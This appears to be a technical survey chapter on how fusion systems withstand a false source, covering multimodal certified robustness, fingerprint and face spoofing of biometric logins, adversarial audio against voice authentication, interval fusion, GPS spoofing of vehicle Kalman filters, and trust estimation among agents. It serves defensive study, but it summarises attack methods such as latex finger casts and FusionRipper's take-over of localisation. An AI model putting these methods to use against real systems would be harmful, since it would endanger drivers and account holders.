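### Certificates for decisions that need both sources

Some decisions require looking at several sources together. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, studied memes whose picture and caption are each harmless alone but hateful together. They found that *MMCert*-style sampling certified none of these memes, whatever share of the elements they kept.

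Certifying a meme's picture and caption separately does not guarantee that the decision is safe when both are attacked. Suppose that, under the sampling rule, the lead is 0.7 and an attack on either source touches 30 percent of the samples. Each attack alone requires a lead above 0.6, so the decision is safe from either one. Together they touch 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51 percent of the samples, which would require a lead above 1.02.

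Delattre and colleagues instead add random noise to the picture and random changes to the words, and calculate the worst case for both at once. The resulting certificate covers up to d changed words together with a picture change of L2 size ε. It applies to "unsafe" verdicts, which stand as long as the share of noisy copies flagged as unsafe stays above a threshold τ. For the picture alone, the certified size is

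σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)),

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is the share flagged before the attack, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on the bell curve. If p is 0.9, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.1 doubles the certified size from 1.28σ to 2.56σ. But a filter that acts on 10 percent of the copies will also flag more harmless memes.

Other certificates limit how fast each source can change the result. For a network that processes each source separately and joins the features in one linear layer, *SAGG* (2026) proves that changing source v alone cannot alter the decision if

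‖δᵥ‖ < margin / (2Lᵥ),

where the margin is the top class's lead in score and Lᵥ limits how fast any class score can change with source v. With a margin of 2 and Lᵥ = 4, the source can change by up to 0.25. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) derives a related bound for late fusion, which grows as the separate sources become more confident in the right answer. Both bounds cover only small changes, so neither protects against someone who replaces the whole camera image.

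*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends patch certificates from single-label classifiers to classifiers that report several objects in one picture. For large models that combine images and language, the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) still describes certifying the whole process, from fusion to the generated text, as challenging.

### What the guarantees cost

The table compares the patch certificates on test images. The experiments used different images and networks, so the rows do not rank the methods.

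| Method and images | Patch | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strips, CIFAR-10 | 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 57.6% | 32 |
| Strips, ImageNet | 42 × 42 | 44.6% | 13.9% | one per pixel column |
| Masks, road signs | 20 × 20 | 93.7% | 60.0% | up to 666 |

An undefended, ordinarily trained ResNet-50 classified 99.2 percent of the road signs correctly, so the certified defence lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. On ImageNet, the strip method took about 2.5 GPU-seconds per image on 2020 hardware, too slow for a car that has to react to every frame. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that a later version built on vision transformers runs faster and loses little ordinary accuracy. D4 adds much less time, taking 0.7 seconds per image compared with 0.6 for a single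 network, but it provides no certificate.

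## Face, fingerprint and voice: when one forged trait is enough

Experiments since 2009 have shown that an impostor can often get past a login system that checks a face and a fingerprint by forging only one of them. The usual backends let a very good match on one trait make up for a poor match on the other. Designers had long assumed that an impostor would have to forge both, because the two traits come from separate sources and a fake finger doesn't change the camera image.

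A login system can refuse entry when the face and fingerprint results conflict and ask the person to try again, unlike a car whose camera and LiDAR readings conflict. This also means refusing some genuine users.

### From match scores to a decision

For each trait, a program called a *matcher* compares the new sample with the one stored for the claimed identity and gives a match score. The scores need a common scale before a backend can combine them. In *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, for example, Akhtar (2012) rescaled the fingerprint scores because the fingerprint matcher gave scores from 0 to 990 and the face matcher from 0 to 1.

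With s₁ for the face score and s₂ for the fingerprint score, the common rules are:

- sum: f = s₁ + s₂
- weighted sum: f = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂
- product: f = s₁ · s₂
- likelihood ratio: f = p(s₁, s₂ | genuine) / p(s₁, s₂ | impostor)

The system accepts the person if f reaches a threshold. The weights in the weighted sum and the two probability densities in the likelihood ratio come from training data. If the two scores are independent among genuine users and also among impostors, the likelihood ratio is the product of one ratio per trait. Suppose a person's fingerprint score is 50 times as common among genuine users as among impostors, and their face score is only half as common among genuine users. The combined ratio is 50 × 0.5 = 25, which favours the person's claimed identity.

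Ling, Rodrigues and Lee (2009), in *Uma Nova Abordagem Robusta de Fusão Biométrica*, note that researchers regard the likelihood ratio as the optimal rule for minimising errors. But it's optimal only if the densities are right, and designers usually learn the impostor density from *zero-effort impostors*, people who present their own face and finger under someone else's name. Data from these people include no cases where the fingerprint matches perfectly but the face doesn't.

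### A forged fingerprint beside the wrong face

The scores in this example are invented. The sum rule accepts a total of 1.2 or more, while a stricter rule also requires at least 0.5 on each trait.

| Person | Fingerprint | Face | Sum | Sum rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine user | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.50 | accepts | accepts |
| Zero-effort impostor | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | rejects | rejects |
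| Impostor with a forged fingerprint | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.25 | accepts | rejects |
| Genuine user in bad light | 0.85 | 0.40 | 1.25 | accepts | rejects |

The forged fingerprint scores high enough that the impostor's total passes even though he presents his own face. The stricter rule rejects him, but it also rejects the genuine user in the last row, who has the same total.

If 4 percent of genuine users fall below the face minimum and 2 percent fall below the fingerprint minimum, independently, the stricter rule rejects at least 1 − 0.96 × 0.98 = 5.9 percent of them, or about 590 at 10,000 logins a day. A bank that can tolerate only 200 refusals a day has to lower the minimums. If it lowers the face minimum to 0.25, the impostor in the third row gets in again.

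### Testing the belief that every trait must be forged

In *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009) asked what happens when an impostor successfully forges one trait, and proposed two new fusion rules in response. Ling and Rodrigues also tested these rules in their Portuguese-language paper with Lee. They created "virtual users" by pairing face images from one public collection with fingerprints from another, trained the rules on 40 of these users and tested them on the other 60, and repeated this ten times.

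Ling and colleagues simulated a perfectly forged face by pairing a genuine image of the victim's face with an impostor's own fingerprint. They set each rule's threshold to accept 0.1 percent of zero-effort impostors. At that threshold, the likelihood-ratio rule accepted 42.99 percent of the impostors with the forged face. The two new rules accepted far fewer, 4.33 and 4.71 percent, but still more than 40 times the rate without forgery.

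Two studies from 2010 extended the test. *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system* reports that false acceptances rose dramatically when an impostor forged either the face or the fingerprint. Johnson, Tan and Schuckers, in *Multimodal fusion vulnerability to non-zero effort (spoof) imposters*, examined attacks that forge only some of the traits. According to Akhtar, their system combined face, fingerprint and iris, and forging one of the three could be enough to fool it. They recommended choosing the threshold at which the system accepts forgers as often as it rejects genuine users. This stops more forgeries but also turns away more genuine users.

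Nearly all of these results depended on simulated forgeries whose scores were assumed to follow the same distribution as genuine ones. *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) tested that assumption with actual forgeries. Akhtar, who belonged to the same group at the University of Cagliari, gives detailed figures in his thesis.

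The fake fingerprints were cast in silicone, latex, gelatin or alginate from moulds of the users' fingers, taken with their cooperation. To fake faces, the researchers showed the camera a photograph of the victim, either printed or on a laptop screen. Akhtar then combined faces and fingerprints from different people into virtual users and averaged the results over 25 runs.

The next table gives his results for latex fingerprints and photographs taken under conditions similar to the login. Every rule accepts 1 percent of zero-effort impostors. The remaining columns show how many impostors get in after forging one or both traits.

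| Rule | Genuine users rejected | Face forged | Fingerprint forged | Fingerprint forged, perfect copy simulated | Both forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 17.4% | 15.6% | 28.4% | 69.0% | 46.0% |
| Product | 5.2% | 1.9% | 63.2% | 94.4% | 66.6% |
| Weighted sum | 5.1% | 2.2% | 64.9% | 95.1% | 67.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5.5% | 1.2% | 64.9% | 95.2% | 66.4% |

With the product rule, one latex finger raised the acceptance rate from 1 percent to 63 percent, and adding a forged face raised it only to 67 percent. A forged face alone had almost no effect. The face matcher was much less accurate than the fingerprint matcher, so three of the rules relied mainly on the fingerprint. This makes the more accurate matcher the better target, as in the earlier weighted-vote example, where the attacker did best by taking over the most reliable sensor. The plain sum gave more weight to the face and accepted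 fewer fake fingers, but it rejected more than three times as many genuine users.

Fusion still gave limited protection. In Akhtar's tests with silicone fingers and photographs, the fused system resisted forgery of both traits better than either matcher alone resisted forgery of its own trait. However, the likelihood-ratio rule accepted 55 percent of the double forgeries even at its strictest setting. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011), which relies on simulated forgeries, concludes that a combined system is usually but not always more robust than a single matcher.

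### Do perfect simulated forgeries exaggerate the danger?

In Akhtar's tests, the simulation clearly overestimated how often the product rule would accept fake fingerprints. It predicted that the rule would accept 94 percent of latex fakes, but the real rate was 63 percent. For silicone fakes, it predicted 96 percent, and the real rate was 20 percent. A cast doesn't reproduce every small detail of the ridges, and the matcher relies on those details.

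For faces, the simulation was accurate when the photograph was similar to the stored image, because such a photograph scored almost the same as the real face. Personal photographs, like those an attacker might find online, scored much lower.

The old belief is still wrong after these corrections, because an acceptance rate of 20 percent is 20 times the intended one. Biggio and colleagues accept that forging one trait can be enough, but they object that a designer who prepares only for perfect copies may choose an unnecessarily conservative system. Results from real fakes are also biased. Victims rarely help to make a mould of their finger, so a thief working from a print on a glass may do worse than these fakes, while a forger with newer materials may do better.

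### Building the forger into the impostor model

One of the two rules from 2009 is an extended likelihood ratio. It keeps the usual formula but assumes that some impostors will forge a trait. Let Lᶠ be the likelihood ratio for the face alone and Lᵖ the one for the fingerprint. If a successful forgery scores exactly like a genuine trait, the extended rule can be written as

f = LᶠLᵖ / (w₀ + wᶠLᶠ + wᵖLᵖ + w₂LᶠLᵖ),

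where the weights are the assumed probabilities that an impostor has successfully forged nothing (w₀), only the face (wᶠ), only the fingerprint (wᵖ) or both (w₂). With w₀ = 1 and the others at zero, this is the ordinary likelihood ratio.

Ling and colleagues assumed that 1 percent of impostors attempt a forgery, divided equally among those who forge the face, the fingerprint or both. They also assumed that an attempt fails 30 percent of the time for a face and 70 percent for a fingerprint. These assumptions make wᶠ about 0.0040, wᵖ 0.0013 and w₂ 0.0007.

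Suppose an impostor forges the face so well that Lᶠ is 10,000, while his own fingerprint gives Lᵖ = 1/100. The ordinary ratio is 100, and a better forgery would raise it without limit. The extended ratio is about 2.5, and no better forgery of the face can raise it noticeably. A genuine user with a ratio of 100 for each trait still has an extended ratio of about 1,170. The extended rule therefore limits what one trait can contribute, as clipping did in the linear example, but its limit depends on the evidence from the other trait.

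That dependence may explain a difference between the experiments. Akhtar tested the extended rule with the same settings, but without the sample-quality scores that Ling and colleagues also used. It accepted 64.7 percent of the latex fingerprints, almost the same share as the ordinary likelihood ratio. A strong fingerprint matcher can expose a forged face, but in Akhtar's system the fingerprint was forged and only a weak face matcher was left to detect the impostor. If an impostor's own face gives a ratio of 1/2, the limit for a perfect fingerprint is about 300, which is probably too high to keep anyone out.

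Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, replaced the assumption of perfect forgeries with a more flexible one. They model the score of a fake as

S_fake = α·S_genuine + (1 − α)·S_impostor,

where α varies from one fake to the next. At α = 1 the fake scores like the real trait, and at α = 0 it is no better than the impostor's own. From real fakes, they estimated an average α of 0.40 for the best fingerprint casts and 0.91 for the best face photographs. A designer can use these values to simulate forgeries and train a backend on them, without making a single fake finger.

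They then tested ten rules on newer collections of actual forgeries that were not used to build the model. Each rule rejected 2 percent of genuine users. The last column assumes that half of all impostors forge nothing, a quarter forge the fingerprint and a quarter forge the face.

| Rule | Nothing forged | Fingerprint forged | Face forged | All impostors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
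| Sum | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% | 9.6% |
| Lower of the two scores | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% | 17.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% | 10.2% |
| Extended likelihood ratio | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% | 13.7% |
| Likelihood ratio with modelled fakes | 0.1% | 31.9% | 3.3% | 8.8% |
| Trained classifier with modelled fakes | 0.0% | 17.9% | 19.1% | 9.3% |

The rule that uses the lower of the two scores accepts a person only if both traits pass the same threshold. This rule performed worst, although it seems the safest. To keep false rejections at 2 percent, the threshold had to be so low that many impostors passed the face check with their own face. The bank in the invented example had the same problem.

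Modelling realistic fakes worked better than assuming perfect ones, as Biggio and colleagues had argued. However, the plain product had the lowest overall rate, even though it makes no allowance for forgers. They explain that its acceptance region happens to fit closely around the genuine scores in these data, which may not be true of other data. In their simulations of stronger fakes, the trained classifier did best, accepting 14.0 percent of all impostors compared with 17.1 percent for the product. Results also varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations of 12 to 28 percentage points for forged fingerprints, so small differences in the table mean little.

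### Sample quality and signs of life

The 2009 rules also account for the quality of each sample. A blurred fingerprint is weak evidence either way, so its likelihood ratio should be close to 1 whatever its score. In the tests by Ling and colleagues, accounting for quality reduced the number of genuine users rejected because of poor samples. It can't explain the improvement against forged faces, because that experiment used only good-quality samples.

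Quality weighting may even help a forger. He could present a good fake finger and stand in bad light, so that the system gives little weight to his face, which wouldn't match. A careful latex cast can produce a clear fingerprint image, so a clear image doesn't prove that the finger is real.

The probability that a forgery will succeed is another uncertain input. Ling and colleagues chose their values by hand, and Rodrigues and Govindaraju acknowledge in *Assessment of Biometric Robustness Against Spoof Attacks* that such ratings had so far been subjective.

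A *liveness check* addresses forgery directly by looking for signs of a living person, such as blinking, or for traces of a fake, such as printing faults. It can fail too, since a video of the victim also shows blinking and head movement, as Akhtar points out.

Chingovska (2015) studied how to combine a liveness check with a matcher when both work on the same sample. Her evaluation distinguishes three kinds of visitor, who differ in which question they fail:

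| Visitor | Does the sample match? | Is it live? |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine user | yes | yes |
| Zero-effort impostor | no | yes |
| Impostor with a good forgery | yes | no |

The face matcher and the liveness check form an ensemble by input, since they share one source, but they test different things. Additional face matchers would probably accept a good photograph for the same reason as the first. A liveness check can reject a photograph shown on a screen because of the screen's reflections, however closely the face matches.

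### Two questions about one recording

Voice login depends heavily on dividing the work between two models, because a telephone call supplies only one source of data. A speaker verification model decides whether the voice belongs to the claimed person, and an anti-spoofing model decides whether the speech is natural or generated. The 2022 Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification challenge tested the two together and measured their *equal error rate*, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal.

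A conventional speaker verification model had an equal error rate of 23.83 percent on a mixture of genuine users, ordinary impostors and synthetic voices. The organisers' two baselines combined it with an anti-spoofing model. The first added the two models' scores, which lowered the error rate only to about 19 percent because the scores had different ranges and the sum largely obscured the information about who was speaking. The second, a small network that combined the models' internal features, reached a little over 6 percent, and the best entry reached 0.13 percent. Both models worked from the same recording, so most of this improvement came from a better backend and better models.

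The synthetic voices in that test came from an existing collection, and their makers had not designed them to fool the entrants' systems. ASVspoof 5, a larger challenge held in 2024, was the first in its series to include adversarial attacks. The attacks badly weakened the baseline systems, but the entrants' systems did substantially better.

An attacker who knows that there are two models can search for a single change δ to a synthetic recording x that satisfies both conditions at once:

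v(x + δ) > t_v and n(x + δ) > t_n,

where v is the speaker score, n is the score for natural speech, and t_v and t_n are the thresholds. He and colleagues solved the same kind of problem in 2017, when they fooled an image classifier and its three detectors together. Kassis and Hengartner (2023) did it for voices in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*. They optimised the sound wave against both kinds of model together and reported success rates of up to 93.57 percent against systems whose inner workings they could not see. The altered recordings still sounded like the victim, and the attack also worked over a telephone line.

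## Fusion rules that assume some sensors lie

A biometric backend that allows for forgery needs estimates of how often impostors forge a trait and how good their forgeries are. Some fusion rules for factories and vehicles need neither estimate. They assume only that the number of false sensors stays within a known limit, and those sensors may report anything.

### Intervals instead of single values

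Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, lets each sensor report an interval. A thermometer that shows 10 degrees and is accurate to within one degree reports [9, 11]. The interval must also allow for any change in temperature since the measurement. A sensor is correct if its interval contains the true value.

With n sensors, of which at most f are false, the rule finds the smallest and largest values that lie in at least n − f of the sensors' intervals, and returns the interval from one to the other. At least n − f sensors are correct, and their intervals all contain the true value, so the result must contain it too.

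Suppose two correct thermometers report [9, 11] and [10, 12], which puts the true temperature between 10 and 11. A third thermometer reports a false interval. With n = 3 and f = 1, the rule finds the values that fall in at least two intervals.

| False report | Result | Does the false report overlap the result? |
|---|---|---|
| [20, 22] | [10, 11] | no |
| [11, 13] | [10, 12] | yes |
| [12, 14] | [10, 12] | yes |
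| [0, 100] | [9, 12] | yes |

The crude forgery in the first row has no effect, whereas averaging the midpoints of the three intervals would give 14 degrees. It also exposes the sensor, because an interval that doesn't overlap the result can't contain the truth. The subtler report of [11, 13] escapes detection and doubles the width of the result, but the result still contains the true temperature. In the third row, the values between 11 and 12 lie in only one interval and can't be true. The rule includes them because it always returns one unbroken interval.

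In *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, Rushby (2002) used proof software to confirm that the fused interval always contains the true value if no more than f sensors give false readings.

This guarantee limits what an attacker can do to a safety system. Marzullo describes a reaction vessel whose relief valve should open when the pressure is too high. The controller opens the valve if any pressure in the interval exceeds the limit. An attacker who controls up to f sensors can't make this controller miss a dangerous pressure, but he may be able to cause a false alarm by widening the interval until the valve opens unnecessarily.

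Allowing for a false sensor can widen the fused interval even when all the sensors are correct. Three correct reports of [9, 11], [9.5, 11.5] and [10, 12] give [10, 11] with f = 0 but [9.5, 11.5] with f = 1.

### How wide the result can get

The result always contains the truth, but it may be too wide to be useful. Marzullo's bounds on its width depend on how f compares with n:

- If f is less than n/3, the result is no wider than the interval of some correct sensor.
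- If f is at least n/3 but less than n/2, the result is no wider than the interval of some sensor, which may be a false one.
- If f is n/2 or more, the result can be arbitrarily wide.

Three thermometers with f = 1 fall into the middle group. A false report of [0, 100] therefore produced a result 3 degrees wide, even though both correct intervals were 2 degrees wide. Adding a fourth thermometer that correctly reports [9.5, 11.5] brings f below n/3. With the same false report, the result is then [9.5, 11.5], which is as narrow as a correct interval.

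With two thermometers and f = 1, reports of [9, 11] and [20, 22] give [9, 22]. The fused interval still contains the true temperature, but the attacker can make it as wide as he likes. This agrees with the earlier finding that comparing two sources can reveal a conflict but can't resolve it.

The result can also change abruptly. If the false thermometer reports [12.01, 14.01], the result is [10, 11]. Lowering the report by a hundredth of a degree makes it touch the second interval, and the result jumps to [10, 12]. Rushby warns that such a jump could cause a "thump" in the machinery the controller operates.

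He recommends a smoother rule by Schmid and Schossmaier, which returns the interval from the (f + 1)th largest lower bound to the (f + 1)th smallest upper bound. This gives [10, 12] for each of the first three rows of the table. The rule also guarantees that the interval contains the truth, but the interval is wider than necessary when the forgery is crude.

For sensors that report only a single number and have no known error limit, *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) measures how far the members of each subset of n − q sensors differ from their average. Here n is the total number of sensors and q is the number that may be false. With readings of 10, 11 and 21 and q = 1, the first two differ from their average by only 0.5, while the members of either pair that includes 21 differ from theirs by at least 5. The method requires n to be greater than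 2q, so that every subset includes at least one correct sensor.

### An attacker who sees the other reports first

Marzullo's bounds hold whatever the attacker knows. In *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ivanov, Pajic and Lee examine how much harm an attacker can do within those bounds. In many vehicles, the sensors take turns sending measurements over a shared cable, and every device on the cable can read every message. An attacker who controls the sensor that reports last can therefore read all the other reports before choosing a false measurement to send.

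Ivanov and colleagues assume that the controller knows how wide each sensor's interval should be, so it would detect an attacker who reported an overly wide interval like [0, 100]. The attacker's interval must also overlap the fused interval to escape detection. Within these limits, the attacker tries to make the fused interval as wide as possible, because the controller raises a warning if that interval includes any unsafe value.

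Suppose two imprecise speed sensors report [40, 50] and [48, 58], and a precise one measures [48.5, 49.5]. Without an attack, the fused interval is [48, 50]. An attacker who controls the precise sensor and reports last can send [57, 58] instead. That interval overlaps the second report, so the fused interval becomes [48, 58]. If any speed above 55 is unsafe, the controller raises a false alarm and cannot tell which sensor caused it.

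If the precise sensor has to report first, the attacker knows only that the true speed lies between 48.5 and 49.5. A false report might not overlap the result once the other two sensors report, which would expose the sensor. To be certain of escaping detection, he has to send an interval that covers that whole range. His interval is exactly that wide, so he has to send the honest measurement.

The example also shows why a precise sensor is worth attacking, as the strong fingerprint matcher was. Ivanov and colleagues prove that compromising the least precise sensors doesn't make the widest possible result any wider, while compromising the most precise ones can produce the worst case for that number of attacked sensors. They recommend protecting the precise sensors first and letting them report first.

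They tested this order by averaging the width of the result over all possible measurements. The table shows some of their results for measurements spread evenly around the true value, with every sensor equally likely to be under attack.

| Widths of the sensors' intervals | Sensors attacked | Average width, most precise first | Average width, least precise first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 11, 17 | 1 | 10.77 | 13.58 |
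| 5, 8, 8, 11 | 1 | 6.32 | 6.53 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 20 | 1 | 6.13 | 6.15 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 20 | 2 | 6.71 | 10.32 |

Letting the precise sensors report first was never worse on average in any system they tried, and it required no extra hardware. They did not prove that this holds for every set of sensors, and they give an example of individual measurements for which the opposite order is better.

### Which sensors can replace which

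Interval fusion requires all the sensors to measure the same quantity, but a vehicle has some sensors for position and others for speed. The condition Fawzi and colleagues proved for recovering the true state covers such mixtures. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) describes it as a requirement that the state can still be determined from the remaining sensors' readings over time after any 2q sensors are removed. Engineers call such a state *observable* from the remaining sensors.

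This is stricter than having 2q + 1 sensors. Suppose a car moves along a straight road at constant speed, and its state is its position and speed. It has two position sensors and three speed sensors, and one of the five may be under attack (q = 1). Five sensors are more than the three that 2q + 1 requires, but the system still fails the test because, without the two position sensors, the other three measure only speed and can't determine where the car is.

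An attacker can exploit this by adding 3 metres to every reading of one position sensor. The false position still changes at the right speed, so the readings from the three speed sensors are consistent with both the false position and the true one. The computer can detect that the two position sensors differ by 3 metres, but extra speed sensors, however many, would not help it determine which is wrong.

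Three position sensors and no speed sensors would pass the test. If we remove any two, the remaining one still gives the position, and two of its readings a second apart give the speed.

*On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (2021) generalises this to a large class of systems. It divides a system's behaviour into components, each of which grows or shrinks at its own rate, or stays constant. At least 2q + 1 sensors must be able to observe each component. In the car example, the critical component is a constant shift in position, which speed sensors can't observe.

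The same paper shows that a computer can solve the estimation problem efficiently for these systems. Without an efficient method, it may have to try every possible set of attacked sensors, and there are 15,504 possible sets when 5 of 20 sensors are attacked.

The condition applies even to a controller that never calculates the state, because Fawzi and colleagues show that if a controller can keep the system stable despite the attacked sensors, a computer can also recover the state from the sensor readings.

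Both approaches also limit how the set of faulty or attacked sensors can change over time. Fawzi and colleagues require the set of attacked sensors to stay the same throughout the calculation. They consider this realistic if gaining control of a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. Marzullo allows sensors to fail and recover, but no more than f different sensors may fail while the computer collects its readings. An attacker who can switch quickly between sensors breaks both assumptions.

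### A filter that weights sources by confidence

Most vehicles use neither of these methods to find their position. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, describe the usual approach, which combines GPS with inertial sensors, often through a version of the Kalman filter. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation. Some cars also use LiDAR to find their position by comparing a laser scan with a stored map.

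The filter predicts the car's position from its previous estimate and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction), with K = P / (P + R).

P is the variance of the prediction (the square of its typical error) and R is the variance of the measurement. If the prediction is much more certain than the measurement, K is close to 0 and the measurement has little effect on the estimate. If the prediction is much less certain, K is close to 1 and the filter nearly adopts the measurement. When no sensor has been tampered with and the errors are random, this weighting makes good use of all the data.

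Like a weighted mean, the filter puts no fixed limit on what one source can contribute. Designers often add an outlier test that rejects a measurement if it differs too much from the prediction, for example by more than three times √(P + R). According to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), attacking a single sensor in such a system is often not enough, because the estimate generally withstands large changes in one sensor.

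That is true while the filter's estimated uncertainty is low. The following calculation uses invented numbers for a car's sideways position in its lane. GPS and LiDAR each have a typical error of 0.1 metres, and an attacker shifts the GPS position by 1 metre.

| | Confident filter | Uncertain filter |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the prediction | 0.05 m | 0.5 m |
| K for the GPS measurement | 0.20 | 0.96 |
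| Largest difference the outlier test accepts | 0.34 m | 1.53 m |
| Effect of a false GPS shift of 1 m | rejected | moves the estimate by 0.96 m |

The confident filter rejects the false position, but the uncertain filter accepts it. Because the false measurement is reported as precise, the uncertain filter's estimate of its typical error drops to about 0.1 metres, and the filter now accepts a difference of no more than 0.42 metres. The next LiDAR measurement is correct but differs from the new estimate by 0.96 metres, so the outlier test rejects the only source that could have corrected the error.

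In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found this effect in a production-grade fusion system for self-driving cars that combined GPS, LiDAR and inertial data. They call it a *take-over* because the false GPS signal comes to dominate the estimate and the system starts to reject the other sources. It happened only when the system was relatively unsure of its position because of ordinary sensor noise or inaccurate algorithms. Their attack, *FusionRipper*, exploits these moments when they occur.

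They tested the attack on six sensor recordings from real drives, changing the GPS data in software. The goal was either to make the car leave the road or to put it in the wrong lane, facing oncoming traffic. With up to two minutes per attack and the best settings for each recording, the attack succeeded at least 97 percent of the time when the goal was to leave the road and at least 91.3 percent when it was the wrong lane.

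Those figures are close to an upper limit, because a real attacker would not know the best settings beforehand. Shen and colleagues also developed a method for choosing the settings in advance. It took at most half a day, and attacks using it still succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on average for both goals. The results come from one fusion system and recorded data, so they don't give the success rate against cars in general, but they do show that attacking one source alone can defeat a system that combines three.

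The condition of Fawzi and colleagues explains why a better filter can't fully solve this problem. The car has three sources, but they aren't always enough to correct a false one. If we remove GPS and LiDAR, the inertial sensors can't determine the car's position, because they measure only changes in motion. A car that knows where it started can add up those changes, but the errors grow with time. The car therefore has only two sources for absolute position and can't always tell which one is false.

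It could still detect the conflict. Suppose LiDAR puts the car between 0.2 metres left and 0.2 metres right of its lane's centre, while the false GPS position is between 0.8 and 1.2 metres to the right. Marzullo's rule with f = 1 returns the whole range from 0.2 metres left to 1.2 metres right. That range is too wide to steer by, but it shows that the car's position is uncertain and that the car should slow down or stop. The Kalman filter in the example instead gave a precise but wrong position. However, an attacker who can't steer the car off the road could still bring it to a halt by triggering this response.

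### Estimating which agents to trust

The Kalman filter relied on each measurement's stated precision. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, instead estimate how trustworthy each source is by comparing it with the others. Their system, the Multi-Agent Trust Estimator (MATE), is for road junctions where several cars and roadside sensors, each called an *agent*, send lists of the objects they have detected to a central computer.

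MATE gives every agent and every reported object a trust value between 0 and 1. It stores this as a Beta distribution, a probability curve defined by two numbers. Roughly, α counts the evidence for trust and β the evidence against it, and the average trust is α/(α + β). Each piece of evidence has a value v, from 0 for negative to 1 for positive, and a confidence c. The update is

α ← α + Σ c·v
β ← β + Σ c·(1 − v).

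An object gets evidence with v = 1 from each agent that reports it, and with v = 0 from each agent that should have seen it but didn't report it. In both cases c is the agent's average trust. The object's trust is then used as evidence about the agents. An agent that reported the object gets v equal to the object's trust, and an agent that should have seen it but didn't report it gets v equal to 1 minus that trust. For both, c is 1 minus the variance of the object's trust, so the evidence counts for more when the object's trust is less uncertain.

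The system has to know what each agent should have seen, because a car can't report a pedestrian behind a lorry. MATE works this out from the agent's LiDAR scan by tracing how far the laser beams travel in each direction before something blocks them.

Suppose four agents cover the same street, and agent A reports a pedestrian who doesn't exist. All four agents and the pedestrian start with α = β = 1, which gives each an average trust of 0.5. The pedestrian gets one positive piece of evidence from A and three negative ones from the other agents, each with a confidence of 0.5. This makes α = 1.5 and β = 2.5, so trust in the pedestrian falls to 0.38. Trust in A then falls to 0.46, while trust in each of the other agents rises to 0.54. In the next round, A's report counts for less and the other agents' negative evidence counts for more, so trust in the pedestrian falls to 0.32.

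The full method gives negative evidence extra weight, so agents lose trust faster than they gain it. It also lets old evidence fade, since an attacker may take over an honest agent at any time. The central computer flags objects with low trust and multiplies the Kalman gain by a factor that depends on the agent's trust. A distrusted agent therefore has little influence on an object's estimated position, even if it reports high precision.

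### What MATE achieved, and what happens when agents collude

Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in CARLA, a driving simulator, with four agents at each junction. They measured the error with a single score that covers misplaced, missing and false objects.

In one case, an attacker made one agent report false objects that stayed in one place. MATE removed 94 percent of the error the attack caused. In another case, two of the four agents reported false objects that moved at random, and MATE removed 76 percent of the error on average. In the third case, an attacker hid two objects from one agent. The combined picture barely changed even without MATE, because other agents still detected the objects, but MATE identified the agent as untrustworthy.

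The paper's introduction mentions the 94 percent reduction, found with one attacked agent, but not the 76 percent. It also says that MATE detects compromised agents with "near 90% accuracy". That figure measures how close the trust distributions came to 0 for compromised agents and 1 for honest ones, not the share of agents that MATE identified correctly. Hallyburton and Pajic tuned MATE on simulated attacks of the same general kinds as those in the tests. None of the attacks was designed to evade MATE, so the tests don't show how well it would work against an adaptive attacker.

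MATE coped with two hostile agents out of four because the attackers did not coordinate. Two honest sources can't normally outvote two hostile ones, but here each false object generally had only one agent supporting it, and every other agent that should have seen it counted against it.

Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that coordinated attackers could support each other's false objects, but they did not test this. In the example with four agents, if A and B both report the false pedestrian and the other two don't, the evidence is two against two. Under the update rule, trust in the pedestrian and in all four agents then stays at 0.5, so MATE can't determine whether the pedestrian is real.

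If A, B and C all report the pedestrian, the pedestrian's trust rises to 0.63. The three liars gain trust and D, the only honest agent, loses it, so the method that isolated one liar now isolates D. In the next round the liars have more influence, and the extra weight on negative evidence would lower D's trust even faster.

A designer can counter this by giving some agents more trust at the start. If D is a well-protected roadside sensor with a trust of 0.9 and the three lying agents start at 0.5 each, they still outweigh D by 1.5 to 0.9. If unknown agents start at 0.2 instead, D outweighs the three by 0.9 to 0.6. The decision then depends on how well the designer judged D before any data arrived, and an attacker who takes over D inherits its influence.

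## Learned fusion when one source is hostile

A designer can check interval rules and trust scores by hand. Many systems that combine a camera with a LiDAR or a microphone instead use a neural network, which learns from examples how to weigh the sources. In ordinary training, every source in those examples is genuine, so the network is never trained to handle a false one.

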